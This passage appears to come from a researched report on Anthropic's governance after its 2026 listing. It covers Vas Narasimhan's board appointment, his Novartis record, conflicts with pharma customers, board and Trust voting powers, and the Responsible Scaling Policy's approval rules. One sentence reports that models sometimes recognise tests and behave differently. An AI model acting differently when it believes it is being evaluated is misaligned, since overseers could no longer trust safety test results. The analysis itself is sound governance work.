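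If the trustees appointed nobody in the six weeks after loops wrote, and nobody else left, the board at the listing consisted of these six people:

| Director | Who elected them before the listing |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred stockholders |
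| Reed Hastings | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust (inferred) |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust |

Razavi's seat is less certain than the others. Preferred stock usually converts to common stock when a company goes public, so she would have needed a new basis for staying on the board.

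## Who is Vas Narasimhan, and does his record fit the job?

Narasimhan trained as a doctor, while the trustees' other choices for the board made their careers in software, entertainment and corporate finance. He studied biology at the University of Chicago, medicine at Harvard and public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School. Early in his career he worked on HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis programmes in India, Africa and South America, according to Anthropic. He joined Novartis in 2005 after working at the consultancy McKinsey, and rose mainly through the part of the company that runs clinical trials, first for vaccines and later for all its drugs. He became chief executive in 2018, as BioCentury noted.

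Thousands of people worked on the more than 35 medicines that Anthropic mentioned, so the figure reflects his position more than his own work. A head of drug development decides which candidates deserve an expensive trial and is responsible for what the company sends to regulators, and a chief executive does the same with less direct involvement.

He also holds several unpaid or part-time posts. He is a member of the US National Academy of Medicine and the Council on Foreign Relations, a trustee of the University of Chicago, and a fellow on a Harvard Medical School board. He sits on the board of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's main American lobby group, and used to chair it.

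That last post complicates the view that he is at ease with regulation. In 2023 PhRMA sued the US government to stop Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, from negotiating drug prices. Novartis brought its own suit the same year over its heart drug Entresto. Both suits were about prices rather than safety, but they show that drug executives sometimes fight regulators as well as work to satisfy them.

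### What he expects from AI

Narasimhan's public remarks about AI are mostly about medicine. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*, he said new models could cut drug development time from twelve years to seven or eight. He also thought better safety predictions could raise the number of candidate drugs that succeed from 8 in 100 to 16.

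Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, had been more cautious in October 2025. Dataconomy reported that he thought AI could speed up data analysis and regulatory paperwork but could not shorten clinical trials, which follow strict protocols. Trials take up roughly half of the twelve years. If he is right, most of the time Narasimhan hopes to save has to come from the work before, between and after trials.

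Narasimhan's statement for Anthropic's announcement did not mention the extreme risks that led the company to create the Trust. He wrote of technology's potential "when deployed responsibly", a phrase compatible with almost any view of how dangerous AI is.

### How a drug reaches patients, and how a model reaches users

Daniela Amodei supported the appointment on the grounds that Narasimhan had spent years getting powerful technology to people safely. How far that experience applies depends on how closely releasing a model resembles getting a drug approved.

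In the United States, a company first tests a candidate drug in cells and animals. Before giving it to people, the company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to block the trial, and get approval from an ethics committee. In Phase 1, the company gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, it checks for signs of benefit and side effects in up to several hundred patients. In Phase 3, it usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more, and must state beforehand what result will count as success. FDA reviewers then review the data, often rerunning the analysis themselves, and can refuse to approve the drug.

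Even after approval, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, and the agency can require further studies, restrict the drug's use or take it off the market. Novartis's Zolgensma, for example, is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of young children. In 2022 the company disclosed that two children had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and said it would add the deaths to the drug's label.

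No American statute requires a developer to prove to a regulator that an AI model is safe before selling it, although governments have other powers they can use against a particular model. Anthropic's staff design most of the safety tests for its models, under a Responsible Scaling Policy that the company wrote and can change. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested some models before release, by agreement with the developers.

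| | New drug in the United States | New AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test? | The company, to standards the FDA enforces | Mostly the developer |
| Who can refuse? | The FDA | Mainly the developer's own managers and board |
| How long does it take? | About twelve years, by Narasimhan's figure | Usually months |
| Who bears the risk? | Mainly patients, who consent to it | Users, and people who never use the model |
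| What happens after release? | The company must report harm, and the FDA can withdraw the drug | The developer watches for misuse and can switch off a model on its own servers |

### Where the comparison holds

Drug companies and AI companies both have to decide how many people to expose to a product they do not fully understand. Both can start with a small group. Releasing a model only to selected testers serves some of the same purpose as an early drug trial, because it reveals problems while few people can be harmed.

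A drug executive also gets used to tests that can destroy a product. In September 2026 Novartis announced two failures within days of each other, one of an important cholesterol drug and the other of del-desiran, a drug for a rare muscle disease. Together the two drugs might have brought in almost $4 billion in sales, according to Bilanz's *Novartis-CEO Vas Narasimhan gerät unter Druck* (2026) (roughly, "Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan comes under pressure"). The company could not change the criteria for success once the results were in. An AI developer that has set its own threshold for a dangerous capability is more tempted to revise it when a valuable model exceeds it, and a director who has worked under fixed thresholds may be quicker to object.

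The data monitoring committees used in large drug trials are another useful precedent. These small groups of outside experts look at results that the company cannot yet see, and can recommend stopping a trial early if patients are being harmed. Narasimhan has worked with such committees for years. He will know how much they depend on direct access to the data, which Anthropic's trustees and directors would also need in a dispute over a risky model.

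### Where it fails

The greatest difference is that Anthropic has no equivalent of the FDA. If Novartis's scientists are too optimistic about a drug, the agency's reviewers have a good chance of catching the mistake, and they do not care about the company's share price. At Anthropic, the board comes closest to filling that role. Narasimhan's career taught him how to prepare applications that sceptical reviewers will accept. As a director he has to be the reviewer, which takes a different skill, though he has presumably learned something about it by watching good reviewers.

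The harms also differ. A bad drug mostly hurts people who take it, and the damage stops once the supply is cut off. An AI model that helped someone design a biological weapon could hurt people who had never used it. If thieves copied the model, the company could not recall it. Unlike a drug locked in a laboratory, a powerful model also poses some risk before the release that the tests are meant to govern, because the developer's staff may use it for weeks or months before the public can.

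Good test results are also harder to trust for AI models than for drugs, because models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic replaces its models several times a year, while a drug's molecule stays the same for decades. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their own successors, the core of its business plan, and nothing in drug development prepares a director to judge that.

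So the comparison supports a narrower claim than Amodei's. Narasimhan knows firsthand how a serious safety process works and what a company gives up to follow one, but he has less experience running one without outside enforcement.

### Novartis's record with regulators

The clearest test of how Narasimhan handles problems with safety data came in 2019, early in his time as chief executive. Novartis had bought AveXis, the developer of Zolgensma, in 2018. The FDA approved Zolgensma on 24 May 2019. On 28 June, AveXis told the agency that someone had manipulated some of the animal-test data in its application.

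The FDA said in a public statement on 6 August that AveXis had known of the problem as early as 14 March, ten weeks before the approval. The agency said the manipulated data were a small part of the submission, that the results in human patients remained convincing and that the drug should stay on the market. But it objected to the delay and raised the possibility of civil or criminal penalties.

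Narasimhan said Novartis had wanted to finish its own investigation before telling the FDA so that it could give a full account, and he denied that the company had waited for the approval. Novartis then promised to tell the agency within five working days of receiving any credible allegation about the integrity of data in an application. In 2020 the FDA closed the matter without penalties.

This episode is more relevant to Anthropic than the 35 medicines. A company had found a fault in its safety evidence, and the people deciding on the product did not know about it. Narasimhan's explanation has some merit, since a half-finished investigation can mislead. Still, if Anthropic's managers found a fault in a model's safety tests shortly before a release, the trustees would presumably want to know at once, not after 15 weeks. The five-day rule suggests that Novartis came to agree.

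The larger penalties during his tenure were for earlier conduct. In June 2020 Novartis, its Greek subsidiary and its former eye-care subsidiary Alcon agreed to pay about $345 million to settle US charges of bribery and false accounting abroad. The Justice Department said that the Greek subsidiary had paid for doctors to attend medical congresses between 2012 and 2015 to win prescriptions, and that improper payments connected with Alcon's business in Vietnam were made from 2011 to 2014.

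A week later Novartis agreed to pay $678 million over US events where it had paid doctors to speak. Federal prosecutors in New York described many of them as shams, a pretext for expensive dinners and fees to doctors who prescribed its drugs. That conduct ran from 2002 to 2011. The company paid another $51 million to settle claims that it had used charities to cover Medicare patients' share of the price of its drugs. It also signed a five-year integrity agreement with the US health department that tightly limited paid speaker events.

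Narasimhan called these legacy matters and said Novartis had become a different company under new leadership. The conduct did predate his leadership. He worked at Novartis during most of those years, but in vaccines and drug development, not in the sales operations at fault. Novartis also signed a $1.2 million consulting contract with Donald Trump's personal lawyer, Michael Cohen, in 2017, under Narasimhan's predecessor. When the contract became public in May 2018, Narasimhan told staff that the company had made a mistake, and its general counsel stepped down over it.

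The settlements therefore give Anthropic little reason to doubt him. They may even count slightly in his favour, because he had to clean up after a sales culture that had put revenue ahead of the rules. The Zolgensma controversy, however, happened while he was chief executive.

### The missing background in AI safety

Narasimhan has never worked on AI safety and, judging by their careers, Hastings and Liddell have not either. His appointment fits the pattern that critics of the Trust had already complained about.

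The usual reply, also made in defense of the trustees, is that judgment matters more than technical skill. The board already has a leading AI researcher in Dario Amodei, and a director from outside the field may notice assumptions that insiders share.

That is less reassuring when the board has to decide whether to overrule Amodei on a technical question. A drug company director who cannot follow the statistics can rely on the FDA to check them. Anthropic's directors would need to hire outside experts or have a specialist among them. The seat Kreps left in May gave the trustees a chance to appoint one. If a safety researcher also sat on the board, Narasimhan's lack of that background would matter much less.

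### A drug executive at a company that serves his rivals

Narasimhan's job at Novartis could also create a conflict of interest if the company buys from Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it does. The April announcement mentioned no business between the two companies, and Novartis is not among the six research partners in Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026).

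Many of Novartis's competitors are Anthropic customers, including Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reported in September that Novo Nordisk will use Anthropic's research tool Claude Science in its effort to become the world's most AI-driven healthcare company. Genentech, owned by Novartis's Basel neighbour Roche, endorsed Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, saying Claude was helping it build the basis for autonomous laboratories. Anthropic's stock market filing includes a case study of Eli Lilly.

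Bristol Myers Squibb, another large competitor, is one of the six research partners. It uses Claude to analyse its confidential data, plan clinical trials and estimate their chances of success, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* (roughly, "Anthropic goes all out into AI drugmaking"). Anthropic and Bristol Myers Squibb plan to expand the work in 2027.

Boards discuss large contracts, prices and new products, so a drug company's chief executive could learn a good deal about which rival is about to spend heavily, and on what. A director would have no reason to see Bristol Myers Squibb's trial plans, however. Before signing a contract, Novo's managers might reasonably ask Anthropic what information reaches its board.

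### Anthropic becomes a drug developer

The conflict sharpened as Anthropic's plans changed. According to TipRanks' *Anthropic’s Claude enters pharma labs as AI push speeds up drug work*, Anthropic presented itself in October 2025 as a helper of scientists, in contrast to Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that develops its own drugs. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* stated the aim of supporting the whole process, from early discovery to selling the product.

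By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was trying to discover drugs itself. It had its own biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). It had also bought Mithril Medicine, whose only employee, Cody Tranbarger, had used Claude to coordinate work at 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months Tranbarger had taken a treatment for a rare childhood muscle disease from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging early results. According to 龙's account, human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

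Anthropic says it will concentrate on early research into diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* notes the worry that it might still move into areas where those companies work. For Narasimhan, the overlap is already fairly close. Anthropic's programmes include work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Del-desiran, the drug that failed in September, was for a related disease, myotonic dystrophy. Zolgensma treats another childhood disease of the nerves and muscles.

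American antitrust law generally bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions where the competing sales are small. Anthropic sells no medicines, so the rule is unlikely to affect Narasimhan soon, but it could if Anthropic's drug programmes became a business.

### Stepping out of a vote

Companies usually handle such conflicts by recusal. If Anthropic considered licensing a muscular dystrophy treatment to Novartis, Narasimhan would tell the other directors about his interest, receive none of the confidential papers on the negotiation, and leave the room while they discussed and voted on it. Delaware law protects such a deal from challenge if directors without a stake in it know the relevant facts and approve it in good faith. Staying and abstaining would have much the same effect as voting no, because a motion needs a majority of the directors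 present unless the company's own rules set a higher bar.

When Narasimhan recuses himself, the directors chosen by the Trust lose a vote. On a full board of seven, his absence would leave three of them and three others, and Dario Amodei could break the tie under the certificate in force before the listing. On the board of six that remained after May, it would leave two against three. The Trust's directors therefore have the least voting power on matters involving the drug industry, where Anthropic is expanding fast.

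Some of those matters are also questions of safety. Anthropic restricts what its strongest models will do in biology, because the knowledge that helps to design a medicine can also help to design a weapon. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets trusted institutions use those models with looser restrictions. Directors chosen by the Trust might be expected to lean towards caution on how loose the restrictions should be and who should qualify, whereas every large drug company would benefit from easier access.

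Recusal rules work for a contract with Novartis, where the interest is plain and the board votes once, but they do not fit a general policy on biology well. Such a policy affects hundreds of companies, and a director who stepped out of every discussion that could help the drug industry would miss much of the board's work. Narasimhan would more likely stay and take part. His experience would be valuable, and the other directors would have to bear in mind where his employer's interests lie.

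### Pay, stock and independence

The trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock. There is no sign that the same rule applies to the directors they choose. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested" but does not use the phrase for the directors.

Anthropic pays its directors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the filing's 33 exhibits include the company's equity plans and a document on directors' pay. Listed American companies commonly pay outside directors a cash fee and a larger amount in stock.

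A few hundred thousand dollars a year in stock is a modest incentive for most directors. Narasimhan earned 19.2 million Swiss francs at Novartis in 2024, so an ordinary director's fee would hardly influence him. But a grant of Anthropic stock made in May 2026 would have more than doubled in value if the listing had reached the valuation that reports suggested in October.

Anthropic had counted payment in stock among the pressures the Trust was meant to offset. If the directors it appoints receive stock on the usual terms, they still have that incentive, and the people with no stake in the share price are the trustees, who appoint directors but don't make the decisions that affect the price.

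Stock exchange rules provide a separate, simpler test of whether Narasimhan is "independent." Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if he is an executive of a customer or supplier and the payments between the companies exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's annual revenue, whichever is more. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Mowshowitz's figure, and 5% of that is $840 million. Novartis could therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars on Claude in 2026 without exceeding the limit. The test doesn't cover competition between the two companies or Anthropic's work for Novartis's rivals.

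The "independent" label matters less at Anthropic than at most listed companies. Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a company where one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, though their audit committees must still be independent.

### Time for two companies

Surveys of American directors have found that serving on a public company's board takes around 250 hours a year, or six full working weeks. A crisis takes much more time. In Narasimhan's first seven months, Anthropic's board had to prepare for a stock market listing.

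Swiss law requires listed companies to limit their executives' outside posts in their articles of association. Novartis's articles have allowed an executive no more than two seats at other listed companies, each with the Novartis board's approval. Anthropic began counting towards that limit in November, when it went public. One such seat is well within the rules and what large investors generally accept from a sitting chief executive.

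Bilanz wrote in September, however, that Narasimhan's seat at Anthropic carried real risk and had irritated some of Novartis's investors. It said the appointment and his wife's new job at an American biotechnology company had fed speculation that he would leave Basel for the United States. The two drug failures came at a bad moment, and Novartis shares fell more than 3% on the Monday and 11% on the Tuesday, their worst day in over six years, which wiped out almost all of the year's gain.

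Two days later Artisan Partners, one of the 20 largest shareholders, publicly called for a shake-up of the Novartis board to improve oversight, according to Insider Monkey's *A Top Novartis (NVS) Shareholder Says ‘The Party is Over’* (2026). Its main complaint was about the company's acquisitions, not Anthropic. Novartis was still under pressure when Anthropic went public. On 19 November, Novartis shares dragged down the Swiss market after a presentation to investors, according to the market report *CH-Verlauf* (2026).

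If Narasimhan left Novartis, he would have more time for Anthropic and far fewer reasons to recuse himself from its votes, though any Novartis shares he kept would still give him a financial interest. As long as he stays, problems at Novartis are likely to take priority over Anthropic, because Novartis pays him to run the company and its stockholders can judge his performance by the share price.

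## What can a majority of directors chosen by the Trust do?

Four directors on a seven-member board can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive and hire another. This is the majority's most important power, because the chief executive and his staff make most of the decisions about the company's models. A majority can also overrule one of those decisions, but only if the directors learn of it and bring it to a vote.

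### What the board decides and what managers decide

A Delaware board normally acts by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting, as long as enough attend. Four directors who agree can choose the senior executives, set their pay, approve the budget and the largest contracts, and create committees. They can also issue stock that the stockholders have already authorised; loops found that this took only a simple majority at Anthropic. A merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation usually needs the stockholders' approval as well, so a board majority can block one but not complete it alone.

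Anthropic's investors used to have some protection against a bare majority. Under earlier versions of the certificate, certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders. Three directors out of five make 60%, and four out of seven make 57%, so directors chosen by the Trust would have needed at least one more vote. loops did not find this rule in the certificate in force in October 2026, but thought the investors' director probably still had some powers under another unpublished agreement.

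Anthropic's managers train the models, choose the tests, hire the researchers, set prices and ordinarily decide when a product is ready. Their authority comes from the board, so a majority of directors can take any of it back. For instance, they could require the board's consent before any new model goes on sale.

It is unclear whether Anthropic requires managers to leave decisions about risky releases to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement to do so. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported his comment after the company had filed its prospectus.

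The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL. If the Trust did choose Liddell, it chose both members of the committee closest to the dangers that the Trust exists to address. A Delaware board can delegate much of its authority to a committee, but Reuters did not describe this one's powers. If it could hold back a release, Narasimhan and Liddell would have far more influence through it than through their two votes on the full board.

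They also reported that Hastings was the lead independent director. At most companies, that person runs the meetings that outside directors hold without managers. Those meetings would be a natural place for the Trust's directors to compare their doubts about a model.

### Elected by the Trust but not under its orders

The trustees can elect and remove the directors who hold the Trust's seats, but they cannot tell those directors how to vote. Narasimhan's legal duties are to the company and all its stockholders, so he could not defend a vote to delay a model by saying that the trustees had told him to. He would have to form his own view of what Anthropic should do. Razavi likewise could not defend a vote by saying that the investors who elected her had told her how to vote.

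In practice the trustees can give the directors their opinion, ask for explanations and replace anyone who disappoints them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a majority of the board would have "accountability to the Trust as well as to stockholders". The more a director wants the seat, the more they fear removal. Narasimhan has a much better paid job elsewhere, which makes it harder for both the trustees and Dario Amodei to put pressure on him.

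Removal is also a clumsy way to stop a particular decision. The trustees would have to learn of the decision in time, agree that the director was wrong and find a replacement, who would need to study the question and might reach the same conclusion. Removing the director before finding a replacement would cut the Trust's directors from four to three, and the directors elected by other stockholders could then match their votes.

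### Balancing three interests

Delaware's statute gives the directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion in balancing stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. A director meets the duty to balance them if he is informed, has no personal conflict of interest, and makes a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

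Suppose four directors hold back a model for three months, at a heavy cost in sales. A stockholder who sued them would almost certainly lose if the directors had studied the test results, listened to the managers and had no personal stake in the outcome. The same legal standard would apply if a stockholder sued the board for releasing a dangerous model too early.

Delaware judges are reluctant to second-guess directors, even those of ordinary companies. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in what the directors honestly believed to be the company's interest. Judges rarely know an industry as well as the people running a company in it, and they see a decision only after it has turned out badly. If they held directors liable for every reasonable gamble that failed, few directors would take one. Decisions at a public benefit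 corporation are even harder to judge, because there is no accepted way to weigh a quarter's lost revenue against a small chance of a catastrophe.

Only stockholders who own enough stock can sue to enforce the balancing duty. For a private company, the minimum is 2% of its shares, which was worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore gave thousands of investors standing to sue, although they would probably still lose.

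Members of the public who own no stock cannot bring such a suit, and realistically the Trust cannot either. Its single Class T share is a tiny fraction of the shares outstanding and carries no claim on profits, so it would not meet either minimum. The trustees therefore have to influence the balance by choosing directors.

Courts are more willing to act when directors have made no effort to monitor a serious danger. In 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream company, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a stockholder could sue the directors, because the complaint plausibly alleged that they had no system for monitoring food safety. On that reasoning, Anthropic's directors would be in more legal danger if they never asked about catastrophic risks than if they asked, thought hard and got the answer wrong.

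### What the Responsible Scaling Policy asks of the board and the Trust

Corporate law does not specify which decisions about dangerous models should go to the directors. Anthropic specifies some of them in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing the most severe risks of its models. The terms below come from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts assess what its models could do, what protections are in place and how much danger remains, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. After that, they send the report, their decision and the staff's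 comments to the board and the Trust.

So the directors and trustees normally learn of the decision after managers have made it. They can still object, but they have to raise the objection themselves.

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls "marginal risk". Suppose the company concludes that AI systems across the industry could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but that its own new model would add little to the danger because a competitor already sells an equally capable one. If that argument is a major reason for the decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

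Under the policy, the trustees therefore have a veto over at least one kind of important decision other than who sits on the board. This may help explain why journalists have described the Trust's power so differently. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) described a trust that controls the board's membership, while the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz credited it with the power to block important decisions.

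| Matter | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after managers approve it | Receives it after managers approve it |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Gives its views on the reviewers | Can request a review and must approve the reviewers |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve | Gives its views |
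| Reports that staff have broken the policy | Receives quarterly updates | No stated role |

The veto is limited because, under the July wording, it applies only if the marginal risk argument played a "major" role in the decision, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The condition sounds broader in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, which says approval is necessary if the decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. The July wording would make it easier for a manager to avoid a vote.

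The veto also applies to Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not publish with every new model. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. A board majority could therefore remove the trustees' veto even if the trustees objected. Under the same rule, four directors who side with the Trust could reject any attempt to weaken the policy.

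### How the policy changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whether or not other developers did the same. The new version listed the protections Anthropic planned to adopt regardless of what competitors did. It separately listed more ambitious protections, which Anthropic recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped developing AI while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

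This argument has some merit, but it makes oversight harder. Directors can check a fixed limit against test results. To check a claim about marginal risk, they also need to know what competitors' models can do and how well those competitors protect them, and much of that is secret. Version 3.0 already required approval from both the board and the Trust, so managers at least could not rely heavily on the new argument on their own.

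Anthropic kept one promise to delay. It applies if the company has, or will soon have, a model that could replace its whole research staff or greatly speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until there is a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances too, so managers could not tell cautious directors that the policy ruled out a delay.

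The Trust gained new powers on 29 April, 15 days after Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, though there is no sign that the two events were connected. Version 3.2 of the policy let the trustees request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and it required the company to brief the trustees regularly (Anthropic, 2026).

These powers partly make up for the shortage of AI safety specialists among the trustees. Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their organisations may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish anything except confidential information. For the first time, the trustees could get an expert second opinion without relying on the company's staff.

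Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Trustees who had to vote on a report might therefore be under pressure to do so before the comments arrived. Anthropic wrote that it would try to have reviews finished first, and might later require this.

### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a new model in two weeks. Some tests suggest it could help a skilled team make a biological weapon, while others do not. Better safeguards would take three months, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide to go ahead. The directors chosen by the Trust would rather wait, and the other directors support the managers.

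If managers can release the model without the board's approval, the directors who want to wait must get a board meeting within two weeks and propose a delay. A company's bylaws usually let the chair, the chief executive or a certain number of directors call a meeting.

The four directors chosen by the Trust outvote the other three, so the motion to delay the model's release passes. The managers have to obey. If they released the model anyway, the same four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

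If three of six directors vote to block a model and three vote against, the motion fails and the model goes on sale. Dario Amodei does not need his tie-breaking vote, which matters only when managers need the board's approval.

Now suppose the managers' case depends heavily on the competitor's model, so that the policy requires approval from both the board and the Trust. The motion to approve fails by three votes to four on the full board, but ties on the board of six, where Amodei can break the tie in favour of approval. He owns a great deal of Anthropic stock, but under Delaware law, owning stock in a public benefit corporation is not a conflict in such a decision unless it would also be one at an ordinary company.

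But the trustees vote separately and can still refuse. An empty board seat would end the Trust's majority but would not affect this veto.

| | Trust's choices hold four of seven seats | Trust's choices are three of six directors |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can release the model themselves | Board delays it, 4–3 | Motion to delay fails, 3–3, and the release goes ahead |
| Managers need the board and the Trust to approve | Board refuses, 4–3 | Chief executive breaks the tie and the board approves, but the trustees can refuse |

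The trustees could also change the vote by filling the empty seat. If they had a willing candidate ready, they could appoint that person before the release and add a fourth vote for delaying it. Two weeks would probably be too short for a new search.

On the board of six, a motion to dismiss the chief executive would also fail on a tie if he voted against it. If he left the meeting because of his personal interest, the motion could pass by three votes to two. His sister Daniela Amodei would be one of the two voting against, and a court might ask whether she was independent either.

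A successful motion to dismiss Amodei would not remove him from the board, because stockholders, not the Trust, elect him to that seat. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' special share determines who holds such seats after the listing. He could therefore stay on as a director and vote on his successor's plans.

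Some directors might not vote as expected. Hastings could accept the argument about the competitor, or Razavi could decide that a scandal over a weapon would cost investors more than a three-month delay. Anthropic also needed a new certificate for its listing, which may not include the tie-break rule.

### What the trustees are known to have done

The Financial Times reported in 2026 that the trustees meet every week and hear about major actions in advance, and that they encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. If so, they are more active than their formal powers require. Most corporate boards meet less than once a month. Weekly meetings would give the trustees many chances to change a plan before Anthropic commits to it.

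The Mythos episode is the most specific example of the trustees' influence, and it concerns the sort of choice that Anthropic created the Trust to improve. But "encouraged" could mean several things. The trustees may have talked the managers out of a wide release, or the managers may already have favoured a limited release and been glad of the support. In the second case, the model would have reached the same people without the Trust.

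The February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy is a less flattering example. The board had to approve it after consulting the Trust. The new version, 3.0, took effect 11 days after Liddell joined, when the Trust had apparently chosen three of the six directors. Those three may have found Anthropic's reasoning about competitors convincing, or may have accepted the change in return for the approval requirement. No director or trustee is known to have opposed it publicly.

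No case is publicly known in which the Trust or its directors overruled Anthropic's managers. Kahn's article and the Reuters article about the Trust's power, both from October 2026, give no example. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in an annual series, ends with a commentary by the Trust, which gives the trustees a regular opportunity to tell the public what they think.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that there have been none. Boards do not publish their minutes, and a manager who drops a plan after a difficult conversation seldom announces it. Ellen Aprill, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, said it is hard to judge how well OpenAI is governed because it does not have to make much public. The same was true of Anthropic while it was private.

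The directors chosen by the Trust also had little opportunity to outvote anyone. They are known to have been a majority for only 38 days, and Anthropic had said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary business. Even if they outvoted no one in that time, that would not show whether their majority is an effective check.

The Trust has probably not used its strongest powers in a dispute with management, because no such dispute has become public. If the trustees had removed a director, or the board had dismissed a senior executive over safety, the news would almost certainly have come out. The Trust may still have won arguments in private.

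Evidence of a serious dispute should be easier to find from now on. A listed American company must report a director's departure within four business days and describe any disagreement with the company that led the director to resign. Anthropic was still private when Kreps left in May, so it did not have to give a reason.

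## Could stockholders take the Trust's power away before the company went public?

Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, its stockholders could have reduced or ended the trustees' power to elect directors such as Narasimhan. If enough stockholders agreed, they could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic disclosed this "failsafe" in 2023, when it introduced the Trust.

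Anthropic said it let stockholders change the Trust because nobody had tried such an arrangement before, and people rarely get a new design right the first time. Trustees elect their own successors, for example, so if they began appointing unqualified friends, no ordinary vote could remove them. But if stockholders could undo the Trust easily, they might do so in the kind of crisis it was meant for. Anthropic therefore required a large supermajority. It also made the required share rise as the trustees gained the power to fill more board seats, reasoning that by then the design would need fewer fixes and the stakes would be higher.

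The company expected most changes to come by agreement. Morley and colleagues explained that the trustees and the stockholders could amend the Trust's terms together. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, which happened in November 2024. Morley and colleagues did not explain this cut-off, but it was probably meant to stop the trustees from rewriting their own rules with the help of directors they had appointed.

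### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large the supermajority had to be. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that without this number outsiders could not tell whether the Trust mattered. If a handful of investors held enough votes, the trustees could act only as long as those investors tolerated it. Stein-Perlman thought Amazon and Google might hold enough. The investors might never need to vote, because trustees who expected to lose their powers would avoid upsetting them.

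Stein-Perlman also took Anthropic's silence as a sign that the percentage would look bad, since the company had almost no other reason to withhold it. If the full Trust Agreement was too sensitive to publish, Anthropic could at least let an auditor read it and report back. Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy but did not want the trustees to be beyond anyone's control, and accepted that some other group might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate.

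One reader replied that few boards work well in practice and outsiders can seldom tell which ones do, so people should assume the Trust was mediocre until they saw good evidence otherwise. Another pointed out that a body can fail because its rules are weak, or despite rules that looked sound. Stein-Perlman was worried about weak rules, which people could settle by reading the documents, but no document could show whether trustees with strong rights would have the nerve to use them.

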